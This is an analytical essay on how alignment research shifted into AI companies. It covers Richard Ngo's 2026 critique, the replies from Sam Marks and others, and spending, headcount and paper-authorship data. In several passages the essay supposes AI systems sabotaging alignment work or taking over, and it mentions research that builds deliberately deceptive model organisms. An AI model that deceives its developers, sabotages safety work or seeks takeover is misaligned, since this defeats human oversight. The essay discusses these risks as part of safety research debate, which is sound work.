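Weeks earlier, Richard Ngo had complained that no one at Anthropic had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push AI capabilities forward. He worked on DeepMind's safety team from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?*, published in August 2026, he argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI that "alignment research" and "capabilities research" no longer mean very different things.

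He complains that people who set out to make AI safer did something close to the opposite, and that their community didn't point this out because it was afraid to criticise powerful people. He includes himself, and says he joined OpenAI largely for money, prestige and closeness to power. He doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

Ngo's first example is OpenAI's work on human feedback. Christiano's plan for iterated amplification relied on the idea that it is fairly safe to train an AI to imitate people. But OpenAI added reinforcement learning in its papers on language models because it worked better. Ngo sees very little in those papers that a researcher who cared only about capabilities would have done differently. He also quotes a member of the team describing ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web", since WebGPT already answered questions and learned from human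 feedback, and ChatGPT left out the unreliable web browsing.

Ngo remembers people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's usual approach of training agents by reinforcement learning in virtual worlds. On this view, speeding up language models would make everyone safer. Alignment researchers at all three companies went on to train language models with reinforcement learning, which Ngo takes as strong evidence that the argument was insincere.

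That seems too harsh. One could reasonably think a model that learned mostly from human writing, with some reinforcement learning at the end, is safer than an agent that learned everything from rewards. But this argument gets weaker as companies use more reinforcement learning, and Christiano's 2026 statement describes agents trained to get as much reward as they can.

Ngo mainly criticizes Anthropic's goal of a helpful and harmless assistant. Making an assistant more helpful also makes it more capable. He thinks "harmless" often meant politically acceptable, and says three of the six kinds of harm listed in an early Anthropic paper were ideological. People had justified RLHF as a first step towards better ways of supervising AI, but he thinks the next step mostly didn't happen, because Anthropic increasingly handed supervision to AI systems.

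Ngo does praise some of the company's work, including Chris Olah's early research on what happens inside neural networks. Ngo started with very different research but has gradually come round to agent foundations, the approach MIRI favoured in the mid-2010s. He hopes a better theory of agents can help align AI systems built with ordinary neural networks.

### Replies to Ngo

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote the most detailed reply. He accepted that alignment research had often made AI more valuable and so attracted investment. He said he would have made the same choices in Christiano's position, so he would need to rethink his own career if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had treated the benefits as close to zero without showing that they were.

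Marks listed several ways things could have gone worse. Current AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, largely because they hold back. They write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They can help with work that is hard to score automatically, such as investigating another model's behaviour. He thought building AI from language models had probably contributed to all of this. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but he attributed most of this to luck.

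Another reply was that if everyone who worried about AI had stayed away, Google, Facebook and Nvidia would still have advanced it with researchers who worried less. Shane Legg had made a similar argument to Yudkowsky in 2008. Ngo answered that a community can't rely on this argument unless it can tell who cares about the risk enough for it to affect their decisions. He thought the community had too often taken people's word for it.

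Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Researchers probably know more about alignment in 2026 than they would if AI companies had never hired alignment researchers. But AI is also more capable, so a fairer test is how well people can align systems at a given level of capability. One commenter thought alignment would be in better shape by this standard if safety-minded people had refused to do capabilities work, because most of Anthropic's staff might then have worked on alignment. Another thought the safety community was still better off overall, but neither offered a way to measure this.

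Some evidence suggests that safety and capabilities research overlap. *Safetywashing*, an earlier study, reported that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with a model's general capabilities. A more capable model would tend to score higher on these benchmarks even without any safety research. The other half measured something more distinct, so the two fields have not merged completely.

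Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies interacting agents, raised a practical problem with staying away. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts. It published none of these ideas, because they would have advanced capabilities, and kept working on theory. Research groups get no credit for papers they decide not to write, and for a time Kulveit's group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Its funding improved in 2026.

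Kulveit also pointed out that people admire Kokotajlo for leaving OpenAI, whereas someone who had refused to join would have got much less attention. Ngo acknowledged that he benefits from the same effect. This effect may help explain why the companies attracted so many people who had doubts about them.

A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff described another drawback of working inside a company. From 2018, the staff advised researchers to answer questions about existential risk by saying that such alarmism came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design". As a result, the public heard less about the risk from some of the people who knew most about it. The advice came from middle managers, not the company's leaders, and relaxing it took months of internal argument.

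Ngo had accused Dario Amodei of being unwilling to delay even OpenAI's influential paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size, data and compute. He withdrew the accusation after readers produced evidence in the comments that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months.

### Chatbots without RLHF

The dispute about RLHF is easier to test than most of these arguments because it concerns a specific method and product. In a 2023 retrospective, Christiano wrote that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by "supervised learning on good dialogs", in which the model learns to imitate good conversations without a reward model or reinforcement learning. If he is right, his work on RLHF did little to start the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT.

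Ngo's main evidence against this is InstructGPT. People preferred its smallest version to GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. But InstructGPT was trained by both imitation and RLHF, and GPT-3 by neither, so this comparison can't show how much RLHF added. Ngo reads a chart in the InstructGPT paper as showing that the small model also beat a large one trained by imitation alone, which would be much better evidence.

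Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, thought the result probably exaggerated the benefit, because OpenAI had trained the model to please labelers and then asked labelers to judge it. InstructGPT did almost as well with labelers who had not helped train it, which partly answers this objection. But labelers may still have different preferences from ordinary users. Ngo first said that Barnes's point changed little, but later accepted that it might greatly reduce the hundredfold figure.

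His other example is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in early 2023. Ngo says it had no RLHF and produced "fairly unhinged outputs". If that is correct, it supports both sides, because a large company was able to release a chatbot without RLHF within months of ChatGPT, but it was a worse product.

DeepMind's experience is similarly ambiguous. Demis Hassabis concluded from Sparrow that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". But he was comparing Sparrow with raw language models, which nobody had trained to hold a conversation, rather than with a model trained on thousands of good conversations.

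Chatbots would therefore probably have arrived without RLHF, and perhaps not much later. They would have been less reliable and less pleasant to use. It is hard to say whether a worse ChatGPT would have attracted users and investors as quickly. Christiano's claim that the effect would have been "very similar" is stronger than the evidence supports, but Ngo hasn't shown that RLHF was essential either.

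The argument also concerns what would have happened if no alignment researcher had worked on chatbots. Anthropic had a version of its assistant Claude before ChatGPT came out and chose not to release it, and DeepMind had Sparrow. Each company could say that if it didn't build a chatbot, another would. But people who worried about alignment were closely involved in ChatGPT, Claude and Sparrow. Ngo points out that the "someone else" who would have built one anyway was often another alignment researcher with the same excuse.

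If all safety researchers had stayed out of AI companies, the delay to AI progress might have been longer. One commenter guessed that the safety community had brought overall AI progress forward by two to four years at most, but gave no calculation.

Marks defended RLHF on scientific grounds. If researchers had skipped it and gone straight to debate between AI systems, and the resulting model had behaved well, they couldn't have told whether the debate had helped or whether human judgements alone would have been enough. Someone therefore had to try the simple method first. This argument justifies experiments with RLHF, but not necessarily turning it into a product.

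Another defence concerns Christiano's motives. He left OpenAI in 2021 for a small nonprofit, where Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, later joined him. A commenter argued that people who mainly wanted influence and prestige would have stayed. Ngo thought the departures fit his own account, since a few years at a leading company may provide most of the prestige anyone needs. He also called Hilton's partial defence of OpenAI one of the very few public discussions of these questions before ChatGPT.

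### The argument about overhangs

Christiano also had a reason to think some acceleration was good. In his retrospective, he argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer. This would have left an overhang, a stock of unused opportunities, such as spare chips or easy improvements, that developers could suddenly exploit. Progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once people noticed their mistake. He thought the world would be significantly safer if training a transformative AI cost $10 billion than if it cost $1 billion.

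If the largest training run costs $1 billion, a rich company can afford one ten times larger almost at once. If it already costs $10 billion, the next tenfold increase costs $100 billion, which takes much longer to raise. In the second case, AI would improve more slowly as it became dangerous, and people would have more time to respond.

Ngo accepts that this is possible but thinks people applied the argument to whatever they already wanted to do. Some used it to defend better algorithms, others to defend more investment or wider public awareness, and everyone assumed that something else would limit progress. He remembers Altman saying that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the danger of a compute overhang. Ngo took this seriously until he heard that Altman was trying to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would increase the supply of compute.

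Some people who made the overhang argument now think AI may soon improve itself very quickly through better software alone. Ngo argues that, if they are right, using up the spare hardware early brought a sudden jump closer without helping to prevent it.

A commenter replied that even this kind of self-improvement would be slower with fewer chips, so it would still be better for it to start before companies build more. Another pointed out that spending on chips looked likely to grow fastest over the next two or three years, just when self-improvement might begin, which would be very bad timing for a plan to use up the overhang first.

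Whether Christiano was right depends on how fast companies would have bought chips if ChatGPT had not existed, which no one can observe. Marks, who defended most of Christiano's reasoning, found the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

### What companies offer alignment researchers

Marks gave three reasons for safety researchers to spend some time on the models a company sells. They may notice simple improvements that a theorist would miss, such as fixing training tasks that a model can cheat on. They learn how training a model in one situation affects its behaviour in others, which matters for longer-term research. They also practise putting safety measures into a working product, so they can do it quickly when it becomes urgent.

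He didn't think everyone should join a company. He listed METR, the nonprofits Redwood Research, Truthful AI and Transluce, the American and British government institutes, and companies' safety teams among the better options for someone who wants to improve the world. He thought employees would lose influence as AI took over more of their research, so he considered it a weak argument that safety-minded staff give a company's managers a reason to behave well.

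At a company, researchers may also be able to hand some of the work to AI. Ngo writes that Anthropic seems to have pushed hard over the past year to automate alignment research, and he suspects that Leike had a lot to do with it. The Superalignment team had planned something similar. One commenter described Anthropic's version as more modest, with automated researchers helping with fairly simple alignment tasks.

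Marks thinks a broader plan of this kind has some chance of working. The plan requires each generation of AI to help people make the next one safe, without taking over or sabotaging the work. Much of that help would be with tasks that are hard to score, such as investigating an incident and reporting on it accurately. Ngo replied that developers have no reliable way to tell how close a system is to taking over, so they could keep believing in the plan until it failed.

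He also objects that an AI able to do alignment research can do capabilities research too. He thinks that if companies had automated alignment research a few years earlier, the agents might well have invented reasoning models, which are far more capable because they work through a problem at length before answering.

Marks now publishes less of his work than he used to. Some of it is routine fixes that only make sense within Anthropic's own training system, and some would reveal trade secrets. Some would make other companies' models more valuable, and to publish that work he has to argue with colleagues who want Anthropic to win the commercial race.

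## Alignment and machine learning compared: timing, size and causes

Companies keep some of their alignment research private, so nobody knows exactly how much of the field is inside them. Frontier companies employ between 14% and about 40% of the people in the field, according to estimates from 2025 and 2026, which differ mainly in which jobs they count as safety work. These companies' share of the best-known papers is much higher.

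### Money and people

Sebastian Farquhar found no company spending on alignment research in 2014 when he estimated the field's budgets in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts. He included organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. For those that also did other work, he counted only the part he considered relevant.

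| Year | Total spending | MIRI and FHI | Companies | Universities and other nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | 47% | 24% | 29% |

In two years, MIRI and FHI's share of the spending fell from all of it to less than half. They lost slightly more of their share to universities and other nonprofits than to companies, mostly because researchers began to spend the Future of Life Institute's grants in 2016. Companies had a larger share of spending on technical research than of total spending, at about a third, compared with 40% for MIRI.

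At the end of 2016 MIRI still had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived, and Farquhar guessed that OpenAI and Google Brain each had between half a person and one and a half people. That makes four to seven people across the three companies. AI Impacts reports that "several key researchers" had moved from MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI. Several people would be a large share of such small teams, so relocation probably mattered a lot at the beginning.

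Farquhar's company figures are rough. He assumed each researcher cost $300,000 a year, including compute and other overheads, and estimated how much time they spent on safety by talking to some of them and to people elsewhere. He put OpenAI's 2015 safety spending at $150,000, which looks too high for an organisation that launched that December.

Spending figures can also exaggerate the shift into companies. If a researcher who costs a nonprofit $30,000 a year goes to OpenAI at $300,000, total spending rises by $270,000 and companies' share of it grows, although the field has no more researchers than before. Farquhar thought such a move could raise a person's cost about tenfold. The increase was probably much smaller for MIRI's staff, because MIRI's budget already came to $250,000 per research fellow.

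By 2025 most safety researchers worked outside the frontier companies. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese listed 67 active organisations and research groups, and estimated that they had the equivalent of 604 people working full time on technical AI safety. Technical AI safety is somewhat wider than alignment because it includes subjects such as AI security. The following totals group his list by type of employer.

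| Employer | Full-time researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 5% |
| OpenAI | 15 | 2% |
| Meta | 5 | 1% |
| Universities | About 130 | 22% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |
| Nonprofits, startups and independent researchers | About 330 | 55% |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together had 85 of the 604 researchers, or 14%. The largest team, with 50, was at the British government's AI Security Institute.

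McAleese found the organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then looked at their websites and guessed how many people at each worked on safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that it had about 18 people working on safety, not 10, and that the list left out many academics and Chinese groups. Other readers thought the numbers for companies were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40. But even if McAleese had missed half of the safety researchers at all three companies and nobody anywhere else, the companies' share of the total would be only about 25%.

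A count from six months later differs sharply. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat puts the number at OpenAI alone at roughly 200, where McAleese had counted 15.

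OpenAI can't plausibly have hired 185 alignment researchers in six months. The larger number probably includes people who test products for dangerous behaviour, deal with users who break the rules, or work on policy. It would be unfair to replace the 85 in McAleese's list with Olson's 373, because that would use a broad definition of safety work inside companies and a narrow one everywhere else. The change would raise the companies' share from 14% to 42%.

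### Papers and citations

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams examined safety research from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. They collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that one of the companies had put on its website or whose first author worked at one of them. They kept the 80 papers about preventing large-scale accidents or misuse and sorted them into 11 categories.

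Thirty-one papers were on improving human feedback and 19 on mechanistic interpretability. Another 10 covered robustness (keeping a system reliable in unfamiliar situations or under attack), and 9 covered tests for dangerous properties. The other seven categories had only 11 papers combined.

Delaney and colleagues then asked how each kind of research could help a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulations, and the usefulness of its products. Research on human feedback helps with all three, because it makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to say something offensive or illegal. They expected companies to favour ready-to-use methods such as RLHF over more speculative ones such as debate.

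Some safety research can work against a company's interests. In "model organisms" research, scientists build a small AI system with a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study it. The results may frighten the public or encourage regulation. They may also increase the company's legal liability, since a court is more likely to find negligence if the company knew how its product could be unsafe. The sample contained one such paper and none on the safety of many AI systems interacting, where it is often unclear which developer is to blame for an accident.

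Agent foundations, MIRI's old approach, fell under the category "safety by design", along with other attempts to find a safer alternative to today's neural networks. The whole category had two papers. The companies hired some people from the institutes but did not take over MIRI's research programme.

Incentives don't explain everything in the sample. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues thought this might reflect the company's history and values more than commercial pressure. They left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how these would affect the choice of research topics.

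The sample also misses unpublished work, which may be especially common in robustness, where a paper can help attackers. The search criteria excluded relevant DeepMind research on interacting AI systems. Because Delaney, Guest and Williams counted only papers from the three companies, their figures can't show what share of the field's papers came from companies.

A cruder study, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 DeepMind papers by their titles. It concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI. This is weak evidence about research effort, because the study counts a short announcement and a year-long project equally.

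In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared companies with universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and six leading American universities. With help from a language model, they identified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability.

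Each author counted for an equal share of a paper and its citations. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations.

| Type of paper | Companies | Universities | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | 255 | 438 | 37% |
| All generative AI, including safety | 1,527 | 3,578 | 30% |

At these 11 institutions, safety research was therefore a little more corporate than generative AI research as a whole. This is the fairest comparison available between the two fields, because the same people used the same method for both. It is weak evidence about the independent institutes, because the sample leaves out MIRI, FHI and every other nonprofit, as well as most universities.

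Companies had a larger share of the citations. Their generative AI papers received 119,845, or 60% of the total, and in safety research Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more than any of the universities. OpenAI's figures are probably too low, because the data left out the InstructGPT paper's roughly 13,000 citations. Google DeepMind seems to have published much less in 2024 than in 2023, perhaps to avoid helping its competitors.

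Strauss and colleagues used a broad definition of safety that included privacy, policy and bias. In their sample, universities now do nearly all the research on ethics and bias, whereas companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release. Companies would therefore have a larger share of the papers under a narrower definition.

A broad definition of AI safety lowers companies' share of papers but raises their share of people, because it brings in hundreds of company employees who test products or enforce rules but seldom write alignment papers. Someone can therefore support the claim that industry dominates AI safety by counting papers narrowly or people broadly, or dispute it by counting papers broadly or people narrowly.

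### The authors of seven landmark papers

Author affiliations show the change on a smaller scale. The table below covers seven influential papers, starting with *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Stuart Armstrong and three MIRI researchers about the off switch. The table counts OpenAI as a company from the beginning, although it was a nonprofit until 2019.

| Paper | Year | Authors at companies | Share |
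|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* | 2015 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | 2016 | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 2016 | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | 2017 | At least 5 of 6 | 83% |
| *AI Safety via Debate* | 2018 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 2022 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
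| *Constitutional AI* | 2022 | 51 of 51 | 100% |

For the InstructGPT paper, the table uses each person's employer at the time of the work, because Paul Christiano and Amanda Askell had left OpenAI by the time the paper came out.

Companies' share of authors rises at every step until it reaches 100% in 2018. Their overall share depends on how it is calculated. Companies account for 84 of the 92 authors in the table, or 91%, but the average of the seven percentages is 71%. The first figure is higher because 71 of the 92 authors worked on the two papers from 2022, when teams had become much larger.

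The steady rise also depends on counting OpenAI as a company. If only people at for-profit companies count, the shares for the first five papers are 0%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 0%. The last figure is 0% because all three people who wrote the debate paper worked at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. By this measure, for-profit companies took over only after OpenAI changed its legal form, so describing this period as a move from nonprofits to businesses gets the date slightly wrong. Counting OpenAI as a company is more useful here, because it was building AI and paying close to industry salaries from the start.

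The choice of papers is a bigger problem. These seven matter to the history of the companies' methods, so naturally company researchers wrote most of them. A different list could end with Christiano's report on eliciting latent knowledge (2021), the TruthfulQA test (2021) and the first paper on AI control (2023), meaning the safe use of powerful AI even if it is misaligned. Only one of the ten people who wrote those three worked at a company.

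So the table can't measure companies' share of the field, but it does show that by 2018 company researchers could produce an important alignment paper without anyone from an institute, which was not true in 2015. It also suggests that company and institute researchers collaborated for a short period in between, in 2016 and 2017.

### Comparing the dates

Machine learning began moving into industry earlier than alignment research did, but the length of the lag depends on the measure.

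| Stage | Machine learning | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| First clear rise | 2004 to 2012, in the share of new PhDs going to industry | 2015 to 2016, in companies' share of spending |
| Acceleration | After 2012, in the largest models and top salaries | 2020 to 2023, in companies' money and models |
| Levelling off | About 2012 for new PhDs and 2021 for the largest models | 2018 for the seven papers, but unclear for people |

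Alignment was about ten years behind machine learning, judging by the first clear rise in each. Companies' share of the seven papers peaked six years after the share of new machine learning PhDs going to industry levelled off, but it was three years ahead of industry's share of the largest models. Although this last comparison mixes very different things, it shows that alignment followed machine learning into industry only by some measures.

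Alignment could change faster than machine learning because it was a tiny field. DeepMind's technical safety group became one of the two largest in the world when three or four people joined it in 2016. In machine learning, even the 221 professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018 were a small part of the field.

The rest of the field was growing during the same years. In *The AI Safety Landscape*, Peter (2016) recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky had complained in 2014 that virtually nobody outside MIRI was working on existential risks from AI. The complaint was somewhat unfair to FHI, but two years later Peter found it hard to tell one of MIRI's talks from a talk by a mainstream AI researcher. He gave much of the credit for this change to *Superintelligence*, which reached both universities and companies. Both sectors therefore started from almost nothing at about the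 same time.

It is much harder to tell when, or whether, companies' share of safety researchers levelled off. McAleese's graph shows the number of technical safety researchers growing by 21% a year from 2010 to 2025, but it doesn't show when the shift happened, because he assumed that every organisation had been its present size since it was founded. The graph therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, several years before the company had a safety team.

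By rougher estimates, companies' share of safety researchers may hardly have changed in nine years. Companies had four to seven safety researchers at the end of 2016 and about 85 in 2025, 12 to 21 times as many. Someone who was in the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people then. If so, the whole field grew at least 20-fold over a similar period. These figures are uncertain enough that companies' share could have doubled or halved, but they don't show the overwhelming move of people into companies that the history of the best-known papers suggests.

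### Testing the causes against the dates

The idea that researchers moved to companies for compute fits the period from 2020 quite well, but not the earlier moves. If it were right, most of them would have moved once their experiments became too expensive for an institute, and people who didn't need large models would have stayed out of companies. Training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, and Christiano left OpenAI for a nonprofit when he wanted to do more theory. But the experiments of 2017 were cheap enough for MIRI or FHI, and by then several of the field's best-known researchers were already at companies.

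Researchers outside a company can do a lot of useful work on its finished models if the company gives them access, even if they can't train such models themselves. METR, Apollo Research and the British government's institute mainly test models, and McAleese counted 100 people at the three combined, more than at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. Interpretability research doesn't require the largest models, and Delaney, Guest and Williams thought universities were well suited to it. The need for compute therefore explains why companies developed RLHF for large language models, but not why they do so much interpretability research.

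Higher pay doesn't fit the timing of the move into industry well in either field. In machine learning, the gap between top salaries in industry and academia widened mostly after 2012, by which time the share of new PhDs choosing industry had already stopped rising. In alignment, Google could easily have outbid MIRI and FHI once it bought DeepMind in January 2014, but most of DeepMind's first safety team arrived almost three years later. Nobody could accept a high salary for alignment research until a company offered a job in it, so higher pay may well explain why people took these jobs but not why companies created them.

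Pay does not seem to have been decisive, because some researchers left AI companies even though they probably all gave up a good deal of money. Christiano left OpenAI for a nonprofit, Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for the British government, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI with no company job lined up. But these are prominent people who could afford to be selective, and a junior researcher with debts might have decided differently.

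Donors mostly slowed the shift to companies. The Future of Life Institute's grants went largely to universities, and in the following year companies' share of spending rose by only three percentage points, despite DeepMind's new hires. Open Philanthropy's large grants then helped FHI and MIRI keep growing until about 2020. Its $30 million grant to OpenAI supported the shift, but OpenAI already had safety researchers when the money arrived in 2017.

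Outside funding probably had a larger effect after 2020. Organisations that started in 2021 or later, excluding Anthropic and Meta's safety team, account for about 425 of McAleese's 604 researchers, or 70%. Not all of them depend on donors, since some are startups and others belong to governments or universities. But the big AI companies have not absorbed most of the field. Machine learning had no comparable group of donors trying to keep research independent of companies.

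Some people believed that whoever built advanced AI would decide whether it was safe. This belief is the only cause that dates back far enough to explain the whole move into companies. It influenced Shane Legg's decision to co-found DeepMind in 2010, the proposal for OpenAI in 2015 and Open Philanthropy's grant in 2017. In each case, people chose to be close to those building AI before alignment research needed much compute.

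Because this explanation fits every date, it is difficult to disprove. The belief was around for years before many people acted on it, so something else must have prompted them, such as visible progress in AI or a company willing to hire. The explanation does make the testable prediction that people who lose faith in one AI company will go to another, or to someone with power over the companies, rather than back to an independent institute. Christiano and Irving both chose governments, and four of the six prominent people who left OpenAI in 2024 went to other AI companies. Kokotajlo's nonprofit and Richard Ngo's independent research count against the prediction.

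Strauss and colleagues also think that ideas about existential risk influenced company research, along with commercial incentives. They describe these ideas spreading through companies and eventually into academia, via centres such as Stuart Russell's at Berkeley. The dates don't support that order very well, because Russell's centre opened in 2016, the same year DeepMind hired its first group of safety staff, and FHI had been part of a university since 2005.

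The institutes' problems came too late to have started the shift. Jan Leike had moved to DeepMind by November 2016, when FHI and MIRI were both growing and donors were becoming more generous. MIRI began keeping its research private in 2018, Oxford stopped FHI from hiring in 2020, and MIRI gave up on its main project that year. These events made it harder for either institute to compete as companies expanded. If they had happened in 2014, there might have been very little independent alignment research for people to leave.

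Commercial value better explains the later growth inside companies. In 2022, OpenAI showed with InstructGPT that a method from alignment research could make a product much more attractive, and human feedback became the largest category of companies' safety papers. A company that expects to profit from research has a reason to hire people to do it, whether or not they have worked at an institute. Commercial value can't explain DeepMind's hires in 2016, when its safety team had nothing to sell, and it doesn't fully explain how much interpretability research Anthropic has published.

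The dates therefore suggest that different causes mattered at different times. Up to about 2018, a few people joined companies, mainly because they expected these companies to build advanced AI and because the companies now had alignment jobs. From 2020, the cost of large models and the commercial value of well-behaved ones gave companies much stronger reasons to expand the work themselves. Good pay made both the early moves and the later expansion easier.

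### Graduates, professors and founders

Companies took machine learning researchers from universities mainly by hiring graduates and poaching professors. They could do neither on the same scale in alignment. In 2014 there was no supply of new PhDs in the subject, and MIRI and FHI together had too few technical researchers to staff a large company team. Even if all seven of MIRI's research fellows at the end of 2016 had joined the frontier companies, they would have made up only 8% of the 85 safety researchers that McAleese counted there in 2025. The rest often came from machine learning.

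The movement of machine learning researchers into industry was much larger. In 2024 alone, 288 new AI PhDs from universities in the United States and Canada went into industry, more than three times as many people as those 85. By 2016, industry had been hiring machine learning researchers for over a decade, so an alignment researcher who joined a company that year may well have worked alongside people who had arrived through that larger movement.

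Alignment researchers also helped create the companies that later employed them, which was much less common in machine learning. Legg co-founded DeepMind, and Dario Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic. Machine learning professors founded startups too, but Google was a large company long before it wanted their research.

Cause and effect are harder to separate in alignment than in machine learning, because some of the companies' pull on the field came from people already in it. Google's salaries could attract machine learning professors who had played no part in creating the company. Anthropic's alignment jobs exist partly because people who cared about alignment founded the company, and supporters of the independent institutes provided some of the money.

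Universities also recovered from their losses more easily than the institutes did. A computer science department that loses a professor to Google can usually appoint another, and it keeps producing new PhDs every year. MIRI and FHI had no regular supply of doctoral students, and much of their reputation depended on a few people. FHI closed, and MIRI turned to campaigning. Dozens of newer organisations took their place outside the companies. One of them, MATS, trains people for research jobs in AI safety, including some at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.
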